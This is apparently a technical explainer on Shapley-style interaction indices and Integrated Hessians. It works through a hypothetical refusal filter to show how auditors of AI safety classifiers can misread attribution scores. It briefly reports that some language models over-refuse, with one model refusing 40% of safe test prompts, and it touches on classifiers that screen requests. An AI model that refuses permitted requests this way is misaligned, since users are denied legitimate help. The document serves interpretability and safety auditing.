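# Feature interaction attributions: axioms, baselines, failure cases and their use in auditing AI models

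## What an interaction score measures

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature a score for how much it contributed to that output. A feature is one part of the input, such as a word in a prompt, a pixel, or a column in a table of patient data. Interaction attribution methods also score pairs, triples or larger sets of features for what they contribute together beyond what each feature contributes alone. Most of these methods come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how players should divide what they have earned jointly.

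*What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, an introduction to the shapiq software library for computing interaction scores, uses the example of a model that predicts house prices in California. For an expensive house near San Francisco, single-feature scores credit both longitude and latitude. When pairs are scored too, latitude's individual contribution disappears and is credited to the pair instead, because latitude affects this prediction only in combination with longitude.

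### A refusal that depends on two phrases

In AI safety, harm often depends on a combination of features. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2025) presents 580 test prompts, in which many safe requests are paired with a nearly identical unsafe one. For example, the alarming verb "strangle" appears both in a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights and in its unsafe counterpart about strangling a person. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee et al., 2026) studies harm that arises from a picture and a caption that each look benign alone.

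Companies already use screening models that have to make such distinctions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor requests to Claude Fable 5, a large language model. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026 it announced a retrained filter that cut these hand-offs by about 85% in the company's tests. An auditor of such a filter will want to know whether it reacts to individual words or to how they combine with the words around them.

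A hypothetical screening model reads a request and produces a refusal score of 0 for "let through" or 1 for "refuse". It gives "How do I strangle a person?" a score of 1, but blanking out either "strangle" or "a person" drops the score to 0. A standard single-feature attribution assigns one half to each phrase. An auditor who sees only those attributions could think each phrase is mildly suspicious by itself, when neither changes the refusal score without the other.

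This affects how people use the scores. Yuan and colleagues used three single-feature methods to find the trigger words behind false refusals, then tried remedies such as instructing the model to ignore those words. Compliance with safe prompts improved substantially, but they warn that the remedies may also weaken safety protections. The strangling case shows this risk, because an instruction to ignore the verb applies both when it is next to "Christmas lights", where it is harmless, and when it is next to "a person", where it matters a great deal.

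### From a model to a table of outputs

In a coalitional game, each player either joins or stays out, but a model needs a complete input every time. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that machine-learning models are not coalitional games by default, and that someone has to turn them into games.

The value function v(S), also called the game, is the model's output when the auditor keeps only the features in the set S and masks the rest. Masking replaces a feature with a stand-in called the baseline. For text, this can be a zero vector or an out-of-vocabulary word (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*). A baseline can also be a distribution, in which case v(S) is the model's average output over many replacements. The replacements may ignore the features that remain, or they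 may be limited to values that plausibly occur alongside them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, notes that these two averages agree only when the features are statistically independent, and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Changing the baseline changes v and may change any score computed from it.

From v one can measure how two features combine. For features i and j in a context T (a set of other features that stay in place), the discrete derivative is

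v(T with both) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

In a given context, the interaction between features i and j is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus the effect of adding i when j is absent. It is zero if the two do not interact in that context. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that a positive value means the presence of one feature raises the marginal contribution of the other, and a negative value means it lowers that contribution.

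The Möbius coefficient of a set S is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. To compute it, add up v over all subsets of S, with a plus sign for S itself, a minus sign for subsets one feature smaller, a plus sign for those two features smaller, and so on:

a(S) = sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T).

For a pair, this coefficient is the discrete derivative in the empty context. It is also called the Harsanyi dividend, and *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes it as the additional benefit of a group beyond what its members produce individually or in smaller groups.

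Möbius coefficients are useful because they let us write any value function as a weighted sum of simple functions called conjunction games (unanimity games in game theory). The conjunction game for a set of features T equals 1 when every feature in T is present and 0 otherwise, and its weight in the sum is the Möbius coefficient of T.

### AND and OR

The screening model above is a conjunction game. We can compare it with a cruder model that refuses if the input contains either phrase. With two features, each model has only four outputs to record.

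| Phrases kept | AND: output | AND: Möbius coefficient | OR: output | OR: Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "strangle" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "a person" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |

The pair's discrete derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. In the OR model, each phrase is enough on its own to trigger a refusal, so their separate effects add up to 2. The output only goes up to 1, and the −1 corrects for the double counting. In both models, the coefficients add up to 1, which is the difference between the output on the full request and the output with everything masked. The coefficients add up to this difference for every value function, as *HarsanyiNet* (2023) notes.

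*HarsanyiNet* also describes each coefficient as an AND relationship among the features in the set. This correctly describes the building blocks, which are conjunction games that can be combined to represent any function. But a nonzero coefficient does not mean that the model's own rule contains an AND. The OR model, for example, has a nonzero coefficient on the pair, although its rule contains no AND.

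A negative pair score can come from an AND as well as an OR. Oh (2026) points out in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that an OR with both inputs active and an AND with one input inactive produce the same pairwise value. The screening models illustrate this if we now mask a phrase by averaging the outputs with it present and absent, weighted equally. On the request about strangling a person, which contains both phrases, the OR model outputs 1 with neither phrase masked, 1 with only one masked and 3/4 with both masked, so the pair scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4. The Christmas lights request contains "strangle" but not "a person". On that request, the AND model outputs 0 with neither phrase masked, 1/2 with only "a person" masked, 0 with only "strangle" masked and 1/4 with both masked, so the pair also scores 0 − 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = −1/4.

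So a score of −1/4 can mean that two phrases are substitutes, or that the absence of one stops the other from having an effect, which are opposite findings for someone auditing a filter. In Oh's tests on synthetic functions, interaction values alone never distinguished the two (accuracy 0), while a labelling scheme that also used the effect of the remaining features without the feature in question got 74–76% of such cases right. In the example, that extra quantity is the effect of learning only the fact about "a person", which is +1/4 in the OR model and −1/4 in the AND model.

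### The Shapley value and its four axioms

The one half that each phrase received earlier is its Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Put the features in some order and add them one at a time to the fully masked input. Credit each feature with the change in output at the moment it enters. Then average over all possible orders. As a formula for n features,

φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

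The two phrases can be added in two orders. In the AND model, the phrase added second gets the full 1, and in the OR model, the phrase added first gets it. Each phrase averages one half in both models, so the models have identical Shapley values, even though one would block the Christmas lights request and the other would not.

Four axioms single out the Shapley value:

- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, the scores add up too, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies the scores by it. An auditor of a filter that averages two classifiers can therefore average the scores.
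- Symmetry: two features that v treats alike get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Efficiency: all the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because Shapley's own version of efficiency already covers features that make no difference. He proved uniqueness in 1953 for superadditive games, in which separate groups never lose by joining up, and *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* gives a simpler proof. The OR table is not superadditive (1 and 1 join up to make 1), but the result holds for arbitrary value functions as well, and conjunction games show why. In the conjunction game of a set T, every feature outside T is a dummy and gets zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores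 sum to 1. Each member must get 1/|T|. Linearity then carries the answer over to every weighted sum of conjunction games, which is to say to every value function:

φ(i) = sum over all sets T containing i of a(T) / |T|.

This form of the Shapley value also shows what single-feature scores lose. It splits each interaction equally among its members, so a phrase gets the same score for AND (0 + 1/2) as for OR (1 − 1/2). On eight real datasets, Oh found that 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical single-feature scores played different roles in the prediction, at least by Oh's labels.

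The four axioms fix a unique score for each single feature, but they do not determine the scores for pairs, or even their sign. Scoring groups first requires choosing the order of explanation, which is the largest group size that gets a score. Suppose it is two in the AND model. By symmetry each phrase gets the same score x, and the pair gets a score y. Efficiency requires 2x + y = 1, and the axioms impose no other constraint. The pair can therefore get all of the credit (x = 0, y = 1) or none of it (x = 1/2, y = 0). Even x = 1 and y = −1 is allowed, which makes the AND model look exactly like OR.

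Each index in the literature therefore adds a further condition. With only two features, the well-known game-theoretic indices all give the pair its discrete derivative, so they agree on +1 for AND and −1 for OR. With three features, the pair's discrete derivative can depend on whether the third is present. Suppose the phrase "in my novel" stops the refusal. The discrete derivative of "strangle" and "a person" is then +1 without that phrase and 0 with it, and the three phrases together have a Möbius coefficient of −1. Indices that give the pair a single number differ in how they weight the two contexts and where they assign the −1.

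### Three claims an auditor may want to make

Suppose the auditor has computed a pair score of +1 for the screening model. One might take this score as evidence for at least three different claims.

An accounting claim is a claim about how an output difference divides among features and groups under stated rules. An example is "Measured against the request with both phrases blanked out, the pair accounts for the whole rise in the refusal score from 0 to 1." This follows by arithmetic from the four outputs and the rule. Someone who prefers Shapley values will report one half for each phrase, which doesn't contradict the first result because the rules differ. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. An accounting claim is therefore safe, though modest, as long as it comes with its rule and baseline.

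A counterfactual claim is about what the model would output if named features changed: "Had the user written 'Christmas lights' in place of 'a person', the request would have gone through." The table can't be used to check this because it has an output for a blank in that position but none for "Christmas lights". In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL refused 40% of the 25 safe prompts of this type, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 refused none. An auditor can check the claim by running the edited request. Oh did something similar with a model of medical insurance costs and found a correlation of 0.96 between a feature's importance in context and a counterfactual check. That importance is the difference between outputs with and without the feature's actual value, so close agreement is roughly what one would expect, and it does not carry over to scores that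 average across many contexts. Chen and colleagues also point out that one common kind of masking changes the values that go into the computer but not the things in the world that those values represent. A reworded request, for example, may come from a user with the same intentions.

A mechanism claim is about how the model's internal computation combines the features, such as "The model has a component that recognises violence against people, and it works by joining the verb to its object." The pair score is weak evidence for such a claim, because models that work differently would also produce the AND column of the table. One might have memorised the string "strangle a person". Another might add half a point of suspicion for each phrase and refuse at one full point, without representing who is doing what to whom. All three models have the same v, so any score that depends only on v is the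 same for all three, though they would probably behave very differently on a paraphrase.

Looking inside the model helps, but the evidence it provides is limited. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If editing the activations changes refusal, then editing there has that effect under the tested conditions. This still does not show that the edited activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against a new jailbreak.

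Park and colleagues found this gap with a measure much like the discrete derivative. They recorded the internal activations of two vision-language models on an image with its text, on the image alone and on the text alone. For each internal unit, they subtracted the two separate activations from the joint one, added the average activation on benign inputs, and ranked the units by the size of the result. In LlavaGuard, a safety model, deleting 5% of the interaction features (selected with the help of a classifier) cut the model's internal signal of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to zero. But suppressing one top-ranked unit also ruined the readings on benign inputs. In Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, editing the top one or two units left the signal almost unchanged.

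## Axioms and formulas of the Shapley-style indices

The four axioms extend to groups with little change. Linearity and symmetry apply to the score of every group, and any group that contains a dummy feature scores zero. Efficiency applies to the sum of the scores of all groups up to the order of explanation. For the two-phrase AND model, these axioms left one equation, 2x + y = 1, for two unknown scores, and larger models leave more scores undetermined.

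Take order 2 and the conjunction game of a set with t features. As in the AND model, symmetry gives the t members one shared single score x and their t(t − 1)/2 pairs one shared pair score y. Every other group contains a dummy and scores zero. Efficiency then requires

t · x + [t(t − 1)/2] · y = 1.

At order 1 there is no y, and x must be 1/t, the Shapley value. At order 2 the axioms allow any value of y, chosen separately for each size t from 2 upwards. Linearity does not narrow the choice, because it only extends the values for conjunction games to all other games. With ten features there are nine values of y to choose, and every choice gives an index that satisfies all four axioms.

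Dividing the equation by t gives x + [(t − 1)/2] · y = 1/t, where 1/t is the feature's Shapley value. So every index that satisfies the four axioms at order 2 splits a feature's Shapley value into its own score and half of each of its pair scores. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove this for the three best-known efficient indices in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Those indices differ only in how much of the Shapley value they assign to pairs.

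Linearity, symmetry and dummy do settle the general form of a score. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, explain that any index with these three properties is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the size of the group and the size of the context. For a group S in a context T, the discrete derivative is

Δ_S v(T) = sum over all L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T with L),

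which for a pair is the four-term expression already given. To fix the weights, each index needs one more condition.

### The recursive axiom: SII and BII

The oldest pair score comes from the game theorist Guillermo Owen. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal's *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to larger groups. Grabisch and Roubens gave it a set of axioms in 1999. It is now called the Shapley interaction index (SII).

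The extra condition is the recursive axiom, which requires the score of a pair of features i and j to equal the score of i when j is always present minus the score of i when j is always absent. The same rule extends to larger groups one feature at a time, so the single-feature scores determine all the others.

The filter described earlier refuses "strangle" with "a person" unless the phrase "in my novel" is also there. If "a person" is always present, adding "strangle" raises the refusal score from 0 to 1 when it is added before "in my novel" and changes nothing when it is added afterwards, so its Shapley value is 1/2. If "a person" is always masked, "strangle" never has any effect, so its Shapley value is 0. The pair's SII is the difference, 1/2 − 0 = 1/2.

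For n features the general formula is

The Shapley interaction index (SII) of a feature set S is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives: SII(S) = sum over all T disjoint from S of [ |T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S v(T). Here n is the number of features, v is the value function, and Δ_S v(T) is the discrete derivative of v with respect to S at T.

If the members of S enter a random order as one block, the bracket is the probability that exactly the features in T come before the block.

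The Banzhaf interaction index, BII, satisfies the same recursive axiom but starts from a different single score. The Banzhaf value of a feature is its average effect over all contexts, with every context weighted equally. The same holds for groups:

BII(S) = sum over all T disjoint from S of [ 1 / 2^(n−|S|) ] · Δ_S v(T).

Banzhaf values satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that if two features are merged into one, so that both are present or both are absent, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. Efficiency would require the values to sum to the output difference, which they generally do not. Grabisch and Roubens proved that SII is the only index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy, the recursive axiom and efficiency for single-feature scores. They also proved that BII is the only index that satisfies these axioms with 2-efficiency in place of efficiency.

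Fujimoto and his co-authors call the recursive axiom "tailor-made" and offer a more intuitive substitute. They define a partnership as a group of features that have no effect until all of them are present, and require its interaction score to equal the score its members would get as one merged feature. They prove that this condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom, given linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom for partnerships. The condition also gives a quick way to compute scores. In a conjunction of ten features, any two members are a partnership. Merging them leaves a conjunction of nine, where each feature has a Shapley value of 1/9, so the pair's SII is 1/9. The merged feature's Banzhaf value is 1/2^8, so the pair's BII is 1/256.

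SII's weakness is that its scores do not sum to the change in output. The scores for single features are Shapley values, which already add up to that change, and SII adds pair scores on top of them. In the AND model, each phrase gets 1/2 and the pair gets 1, for a total of 2, but the output rises by only 1.

### Restoring efficiency with n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, repair this by keeping SII for the largest groups and correcting the scores of the smaller ones. The n in "n-Shapley values" is the order of explanation, not the number of features. At order 2, a case that Lundberg and colleagues had already proposed, the scores are

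pair score = SII(i, j),

single score = φ(i) − 1/2 · sum over all other j of SII(i, j).

In the AND model each phrase falls from 1/2 to 0, the pair keeps its 1, and the total is right.

Higher orders need further corrections, whose sizes are the Bernoulli numbers: B_0 = 1, B_1 = −1/2, B_2 = 1/6, B_3 = 0 and so on. At order ℓ, the score of a group S is

sum over all K disjoint from S with |S| + |K| ≤ ℓ of B_|K| · SII(S with K).

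These coefficients follow from efficiency by counting. Suppose the scores up to order 2 already sum correctly, and we add triples. Each triple contributes its own SII once, B_1 times that amount to each of its three pairs, and B_2 times that amount to each of its three members. The total stays correct only if 1 + 3 · B_1 + 3 · B_2 = 0, so B_1 = −1/2 gives B_2 = 1/6.

When the order equals the number of features, the n-Shapley values are the Möbius coefficients. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) applies the recursion to value functions defined by causal interventions.

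The repair has a drawback, as the ten-feature conjunction shows. Each feature starts with a Shapley value of 1/10 and loses half of each of its nine pair scores of 1/9, which leaves −2/5. The scores still sum correctly, since ten singles at −2/5 and 45 pairs at 1/9 make −4 + 5 = 1. But adding one of these features can never lower the output, so a score of −2/5 is hard to explain. Dhamdhere and colleagues raised this objection to the order-2 correction in 2020. They argued that SII inflates the pair scores, so subtracting them can leave the single scores with the wrong sign.

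### Interaction distribution: Shapley-Taylor

The Shapley-Taylor index drops the recursive axiom and requires efficiency from the start. It also adds an axiom called interaction distribution, under which, in the conjunction game of a set T, any proper subset of T smaller than the order of explanation must score zero. This is meant to keep the effects of large groups out of the scores of small ones. For example, if a model refuses only when three phrases appear together, no single phrase should get any credit for the refusal at order 2.

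The proof that only one index satisfies all five axioms follows the basis argument used for the Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey note that this argument recurs in later characterizations. Let k be the order of explanation, and take the conjunction game of a set T with t members.

1. A group with any feature outside T contains a dummy, so it scores 0.
2. A group inside T with fewer than k members scores 0 by interaction distribution, unless it is T itself.
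3. If t is less than k, only T remains, and efficiency gives it the full 1. If t is at least k, the subsets of T with exactly k members remain. Symmetry makes their scores equal and efficiency makes them sum to 1, so each gets 1 divided by the number of such subsets.
4. Linearity carries these scores over to every value function, as it did for the Shapley value.

At order 2 this gives

single score = a({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅),

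pair score = sum over all T containing i and j of a(T) / [ |T|(|T| − 1)/2 ].

The argument shows that at most one such index exists. To show that one does exist, Dhamdhere and colleagues construct it from random orders. They put the features in a random order, take the features that come before both i and j as the context, and compute the pair's discrete derivative there. The pair's score is the average of this derivative over all orders. In the filter with the exception for novels, "in my novel" comes before both of the other phrases in one third of the orders. The derivative is 0 in those orders and 1 in the rest, so the pair "strangle" and "a person" scores 2/3, compared with 1/2 under SII.

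### Best weighted fit: Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf

Tsai and colleagues start from another property of the Shapley value. Suppose we assign one number to each feature and predict v(S) for every set S by adding up the numbers of the features in S. The predictions must be exact for the empty set and the full set, and they should minimize the weighted squared error over the sets in between. For suitable weights, the best numbers are the Shapley values, a result that Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, trace to Charnes and colleagues (1988).

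Faith-Shap keeps this regression and adds terms for groups. At order ℓ it chooses the scores E that minimize

sum over all S of μ(S) · [ v(S) − sum over all T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ ℓ of E(T) ]²,

where E(∅) is a constant term and the weight of a set with s of the n features is

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) · s · (n − s) ].

The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the fit must be exact there. The other weights vary widely. With ten features, a masked input that keeps one feature has 70 times the weight of one that keeps five.

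Tsai and colleagues prove that scores from any regression of this kind are linear. The scores are symmetric exactly when μ depends only on the size of S, and efficient exactly when the fit is exact for the empty set and the full feature set. Adding the dummy axiom leaves only the weights above. Faith-Shap is therefore the only index that satisfies the four axioms and comes from a weighted regression. The regression requirement is needed for uniqueness because Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values also satisfy the four axioms.

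At order 2 the scores in terms of Möbius coefficients simplify to

pair score = sum over all T containing i and j of 6 · a(T) / [ |T|(|T| + 1) ],

single score = a({i}) − sum over all T containing i with |T| ≥ 3 of 2(|T| − 2) · a(T) / [ |T|(|T| + 1) ].

In the filter with the exception for novels, each phrase gets 1/6. The pair "strangle" and "a person" gets 1/2, and the other two pairs get −1/2 each. Shapley-Taylor gives each single phrase 0, the pair "strangle" and "a person" 2/3, and the other two pairs −1/3 each. Adding up the scores of the phrases and pairs in each masked request shows how closely each index reproduces the filter.

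| Phrases kept | Refusal score | Shapley-Taylor sum | Faith-Shap sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "strangle" | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| "a person" | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| "in my novel" | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| "strangle", "a person" | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| "strangle", "in my novel" | 0 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| "a person", "in my novel" | 0 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for single phrases and off by 1/3 on every pair. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 on every single phrase and every pair. With three features, these six rows have equal weight, and the total squared error is 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap.

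Replacing efficiency with a form of 2-efficiency for groups gives a Banzhaf version of the same approach, which Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. The regression must then weight all masked inputs equally, and it no longer has to match the model exactly when all features are masked or when none are. Its scores equal those of BII only for the largest groups it covers.

All six indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy. They differ on the remaining conditions.

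| Index | Efficiency over all groups | Recursive axiom | 2-efficiency for groups | Interaction distribution | Best weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | no | yes | no | no | no |
| BII | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| n-Shapley | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | yes | no | yes |

### The dispute over the extra conditions

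Each side describes its own condition as the natural one. Tsai and colleagues argue that the recursive axiom mainly serves to secure uniqueness, possibly at the expense of other properties. They also object that SII and BII ignore the order of explanation. A pair gets the same score whether or not the explanation also covers triples, so the scores at different levels are not designed to sum to the whole. I think this objection is right for accounting claims, because an auditor who writes that a pair "accounts for" some share of a refusal needs shares that do. But SII does not need to sum to anything to measure how much two features affect each other on average, and the partnership condition gives it a clear meaning.

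Tsai and colleagues object that interaction distribution favors the largest groups. Below the top order, a Shapley-Taylor score depends only on what the group does when everything else is masked. If a filter never reacts to any phrase on its own, every single-phrase score at order 2 is zero, whatever the phrases do in longer requests. By contrast, much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from averaging over all contexts. Pair scores at order 2 are also distorted because they include the effects of all larger groups, and in some games the pair scores have the opposite sign from Faith-Shap's.

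Dhamdhere and colleagues concede part of this. They describe the top-order scores as reductive because these mix pair effects with the effects of larger groups of features, and answer that raising the order of explanation reduces the problem but lengthens the explanation. Anyone can check one of their single-feature scores with two runs of the model, one with everything masked and one with only that feature restored.

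Faith-Shap has its own weaknesses. Fumagalli and colleagues note that nobody has found a simple formula for its lower-order scores in terms of discrete derivatives, which makes it harder to say what those scores measure. The best fit can also be poor. In the ten-feature conjunction, Faith-Shap gives each feature −8/55 and each pair 3/55. For an input that keeps nine of the ten features, the scores add up to 36/55, or about 0.65, but the model outputs 0. An auditor who used them to predict the effect of removing one phrase would be badly wrong. Which fit counts as best also depends on the weights, which come from the axioms rather than from any judgment about which masked inputs matter in practice.

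The uniqueness theorems cannot settle the dispute, because each assumes the condition in question. They also take the value function as given. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) point out in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that several methods can contradict each other in practice while satisfying the same axioms, even axioms that supposedly single out one method.

### Pair scores as averages along a diagonal

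At order 2 the pair scores of SII, BII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are all averages of the same curve. The curve comes from the multilinear extension of v, which turns a function of sets into a function of probabilities. Let each feature i stay in the input with probability x_i, independently of the others, and let g be the expected output:

g(x_1, …, x_n) = sum over all T of v(T) · (product of x_i for i in T) · (product of 1 − x_i for i not in T).

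Now give every feature the same probability t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the input moves along the diagonal of a cube from everything masked to everything present. At each point, take the derivative of g with respect to x_i and x_j. The result, D(t), is the pair's average discrete derivative when each of the other features is present with probability t. In terms of Möbius coefficients,

D(t) = sum over all T containing i and j of a(T) · t^(|T|−2).

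Each index averages D(t) with its own weights:

| Index | Weight at t | Where the weight lies |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 1 | evenly along the diagonal |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(1 − t) | mostly where few other features are present |
| Faith-Shap | 6t(1 − t) | mostly around the middle |
| BII | all at t = 1/2 | exactly at the middle |

Fujimoto and colleagues prove a general formula of this kind that covers SII and BII. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the Shapley-Taylor weight from a Taylor series, which gave the index its name. Tsai and colleagues derive the weight for the top-order scores of Faith-Shap.

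Random arrival times make some of these weights easier to understand. Let every feature arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1, so that at time t each of the others is present with probability t. SII treats the pair as one block with a single arrival time, so it weights all times equally. Shapley-Taylor measures the interaction when the earlier of the two features arrives, so its weight is the density of that arrival time, 2(1 − t). Fujimoto and colleagues discuss a "chaining" index whose weight for pairs is 2t, the density of the later arrival time.

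The weights matter for an audit because they determine which inputs a score describes. Three quarters of the Shapley-Taylor weight lies below t = 1/2, where most of the request is missing. Someone who wants to know how two phrases interact in the request as the user wrote it needs the interaction at t = 1, where everything else is present. None of the four indices concentrates its weight there. The discrete derivative at that point takes only four runs of the model, and Fujimoto and colleagues treat it as a separate index.

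In the filter with the exception for novels, "strangle" and "a person" interact only when "in my novel" is absent, so D(t) = 1 − t for that pair. The average of D(t) is 1/2 under SII, Faith-Shap and BII, whose weights are all symmetric around t = 1/2, and 2/3 under Shapley-Taylor. SII, Faith-Shap and BII always agree when no effect involves more than three features, but they can differ when an effect involves four or more.

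D(t) is a polynomial of degree at most n − 2, so its values at n − 1 points determine it. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses this to integrate D(t) exactly for SII. The same polynomial would also yield the other three pair scores.

### One pair inside a ten-feature conjunction

Imagine a filter that blocks a document only if all ten steps of a dangerous procedure appear in it. For any two steps, D(t) = t^8, because the pair makes a difference only when the other eight are present. The four averages are:

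- SII: the integral of t^8, which is 1/9, or about 0.111.
- Faith-Shap: the integral of 6t(1 − t) · t^8, which is 6 · (1/10 − 1/11) = 3/55, or about 0.055.
- Shapley-Taylor: the integral of 2(1 − t) · t^8, which is 2 · (1/9 − 1/10) = 1/45, or about 0.022.
- BII: (1/2)^8 = 1/256, or about 0.004.

For the same pair, model and baseline, the largest score is 28 times the smallest. The SII scores of the 45 pairs add up to 5, although the output rises by only 1. The Shapley-Taylor scores of the pairs add up to exactly 1. Their Faith-Shap scores add up to 27/11, and negative scores for single features bring the total back to 1.

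Such differences can change which pairs an auditor looks at first. Suppose the filter's score also rises by 0.03 whenever two other phrases appear together, regardless of the rest of the document. All four indices give that pair 0.03. SII and Faith-Shap rank it below every pair of steps in the procedure, while Shapley-Taylor and BII rank it above them. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the steps interact strongly in one rare context and not at all in the others, and the indices weight that context differently.

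### When the indices agree

If no effect exceeds order 2, every Möbius coefficient for three or more features is zero, and D(t) equals the pair's own coefficient a({i, j}) for every t. Averaging D(t) with any weights that sum to 1 therefore gives a({i, j}), so SII, BII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the pair that score.

The single-feature scores still differ, because Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give feature i its own coefficient a({i}), while SII and BII add to this half the coefficient of each pair that contains i. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the three efficient indices agree at any order of explanation, provided that no effect in v involves more features than that order. Enouen and Liu also prove a converse for Faith-Shap. Its scores at order k can fully determine which model in a given class produced them only if no model in the class has effects among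 more than k features.

Real models often fail this condition. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on effects among many features at once. The condition applies to v, which depends on the baseline as well as the model, so the same model can meet it under one baseline and fail it under another.

An auditor can test it for a given pair by estimating D(t) at several values of t. A flat curve means that the four indices agree on that pair, even if larger effects exist elsewhere in the model or cancel out. If the curve slopes, reporting it with the score shows readers in which contexts the two features interact, which they can't see from a single average.

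## Integrated Hessians and interactions from gradients

SII, BII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap use only inputs whose features are each either present or masked. When the features are numbers, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel, one can instead move them all gradually from the baseline to the input and record how the model responds along the way. This also works for words, because a language model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding.

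Integrated Gradients, or IG, which Mukund Sundararajan and two colleagues introduced in 2017, does this for single features. It takes the derivative of the output with respect to a feature, averages it along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x, and multiplies by the distance the feature travels:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ ∂_i f(b + α(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Here ∂_i f is the derivative of the model f with respect to feature i. The scores sum to f(x) − f(b), a property known as completeness in the gradient literature and efficiency in game theory. IG is a version of the Aumann-Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with continuous players.

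### Applying IG to its own output

A feature's IG score is a function of x, so it has derivatives. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) uses this to score pairs of features. It applies IG a second time, to the score of feature i, to measure how much feature j contributed to that score. The method is called Integrated Hessians (IH), after the Hessian, the matrix of a function's second derivatives. An earlier version of the paper (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the full derivation, which has three steps for two different features.

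1. Differentiate IG_i with respect to x_j. This gives (x_i − b_i) · ∫ α · ∂_ij f(b + α(x − b)) dα. The factor α appears because moving x_j by one unit moves the point on the path by only α.
2. Evaluate this derivative at b + β(x − b), a point on the second path. The distance x_i − b_i shrinks to β(x_i − b_i), and the point inside f becomes b + αβ(x − b).
3. Average over β and multiply by x_j − b_j.

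The result is

Γ(i, j) = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂_ij f(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

When j equals i, the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γ(i, i) = (x_i − b_i) · ∫∫ ∂_i f(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ + (x_i − b_i)² · ∫∫ αβ · ∂_ii f(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

Janizek and colleagues call Γ(i, i) the main effect of feature i. Each pair of features appears twice in the matrix, as Γ(i, j) and Γ(j, i). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, therefore use 2Γ(i, j) as the pair's score, which makes it comparable to the pair scores of the Shapley-style indices.

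IH inherits completeness from IG. IG_i is zero at the baseline, so the entries Γ(i, j) for a fixed i sum to IG_i(x), and the whole matrix sums to f(x) − f(b). A feature's IG score is its main effect plus half of each of its pair scores, just as the efficient indices split the Shapley value. IH is linear because IG is. It is symmetric, with Γ(i, j) = Γ(j, i), whenever the second derivatives are continuous, and two features that the model treats alike get the same scores if their values and baselines also match. All scores involving a feature that f ignores are zero.

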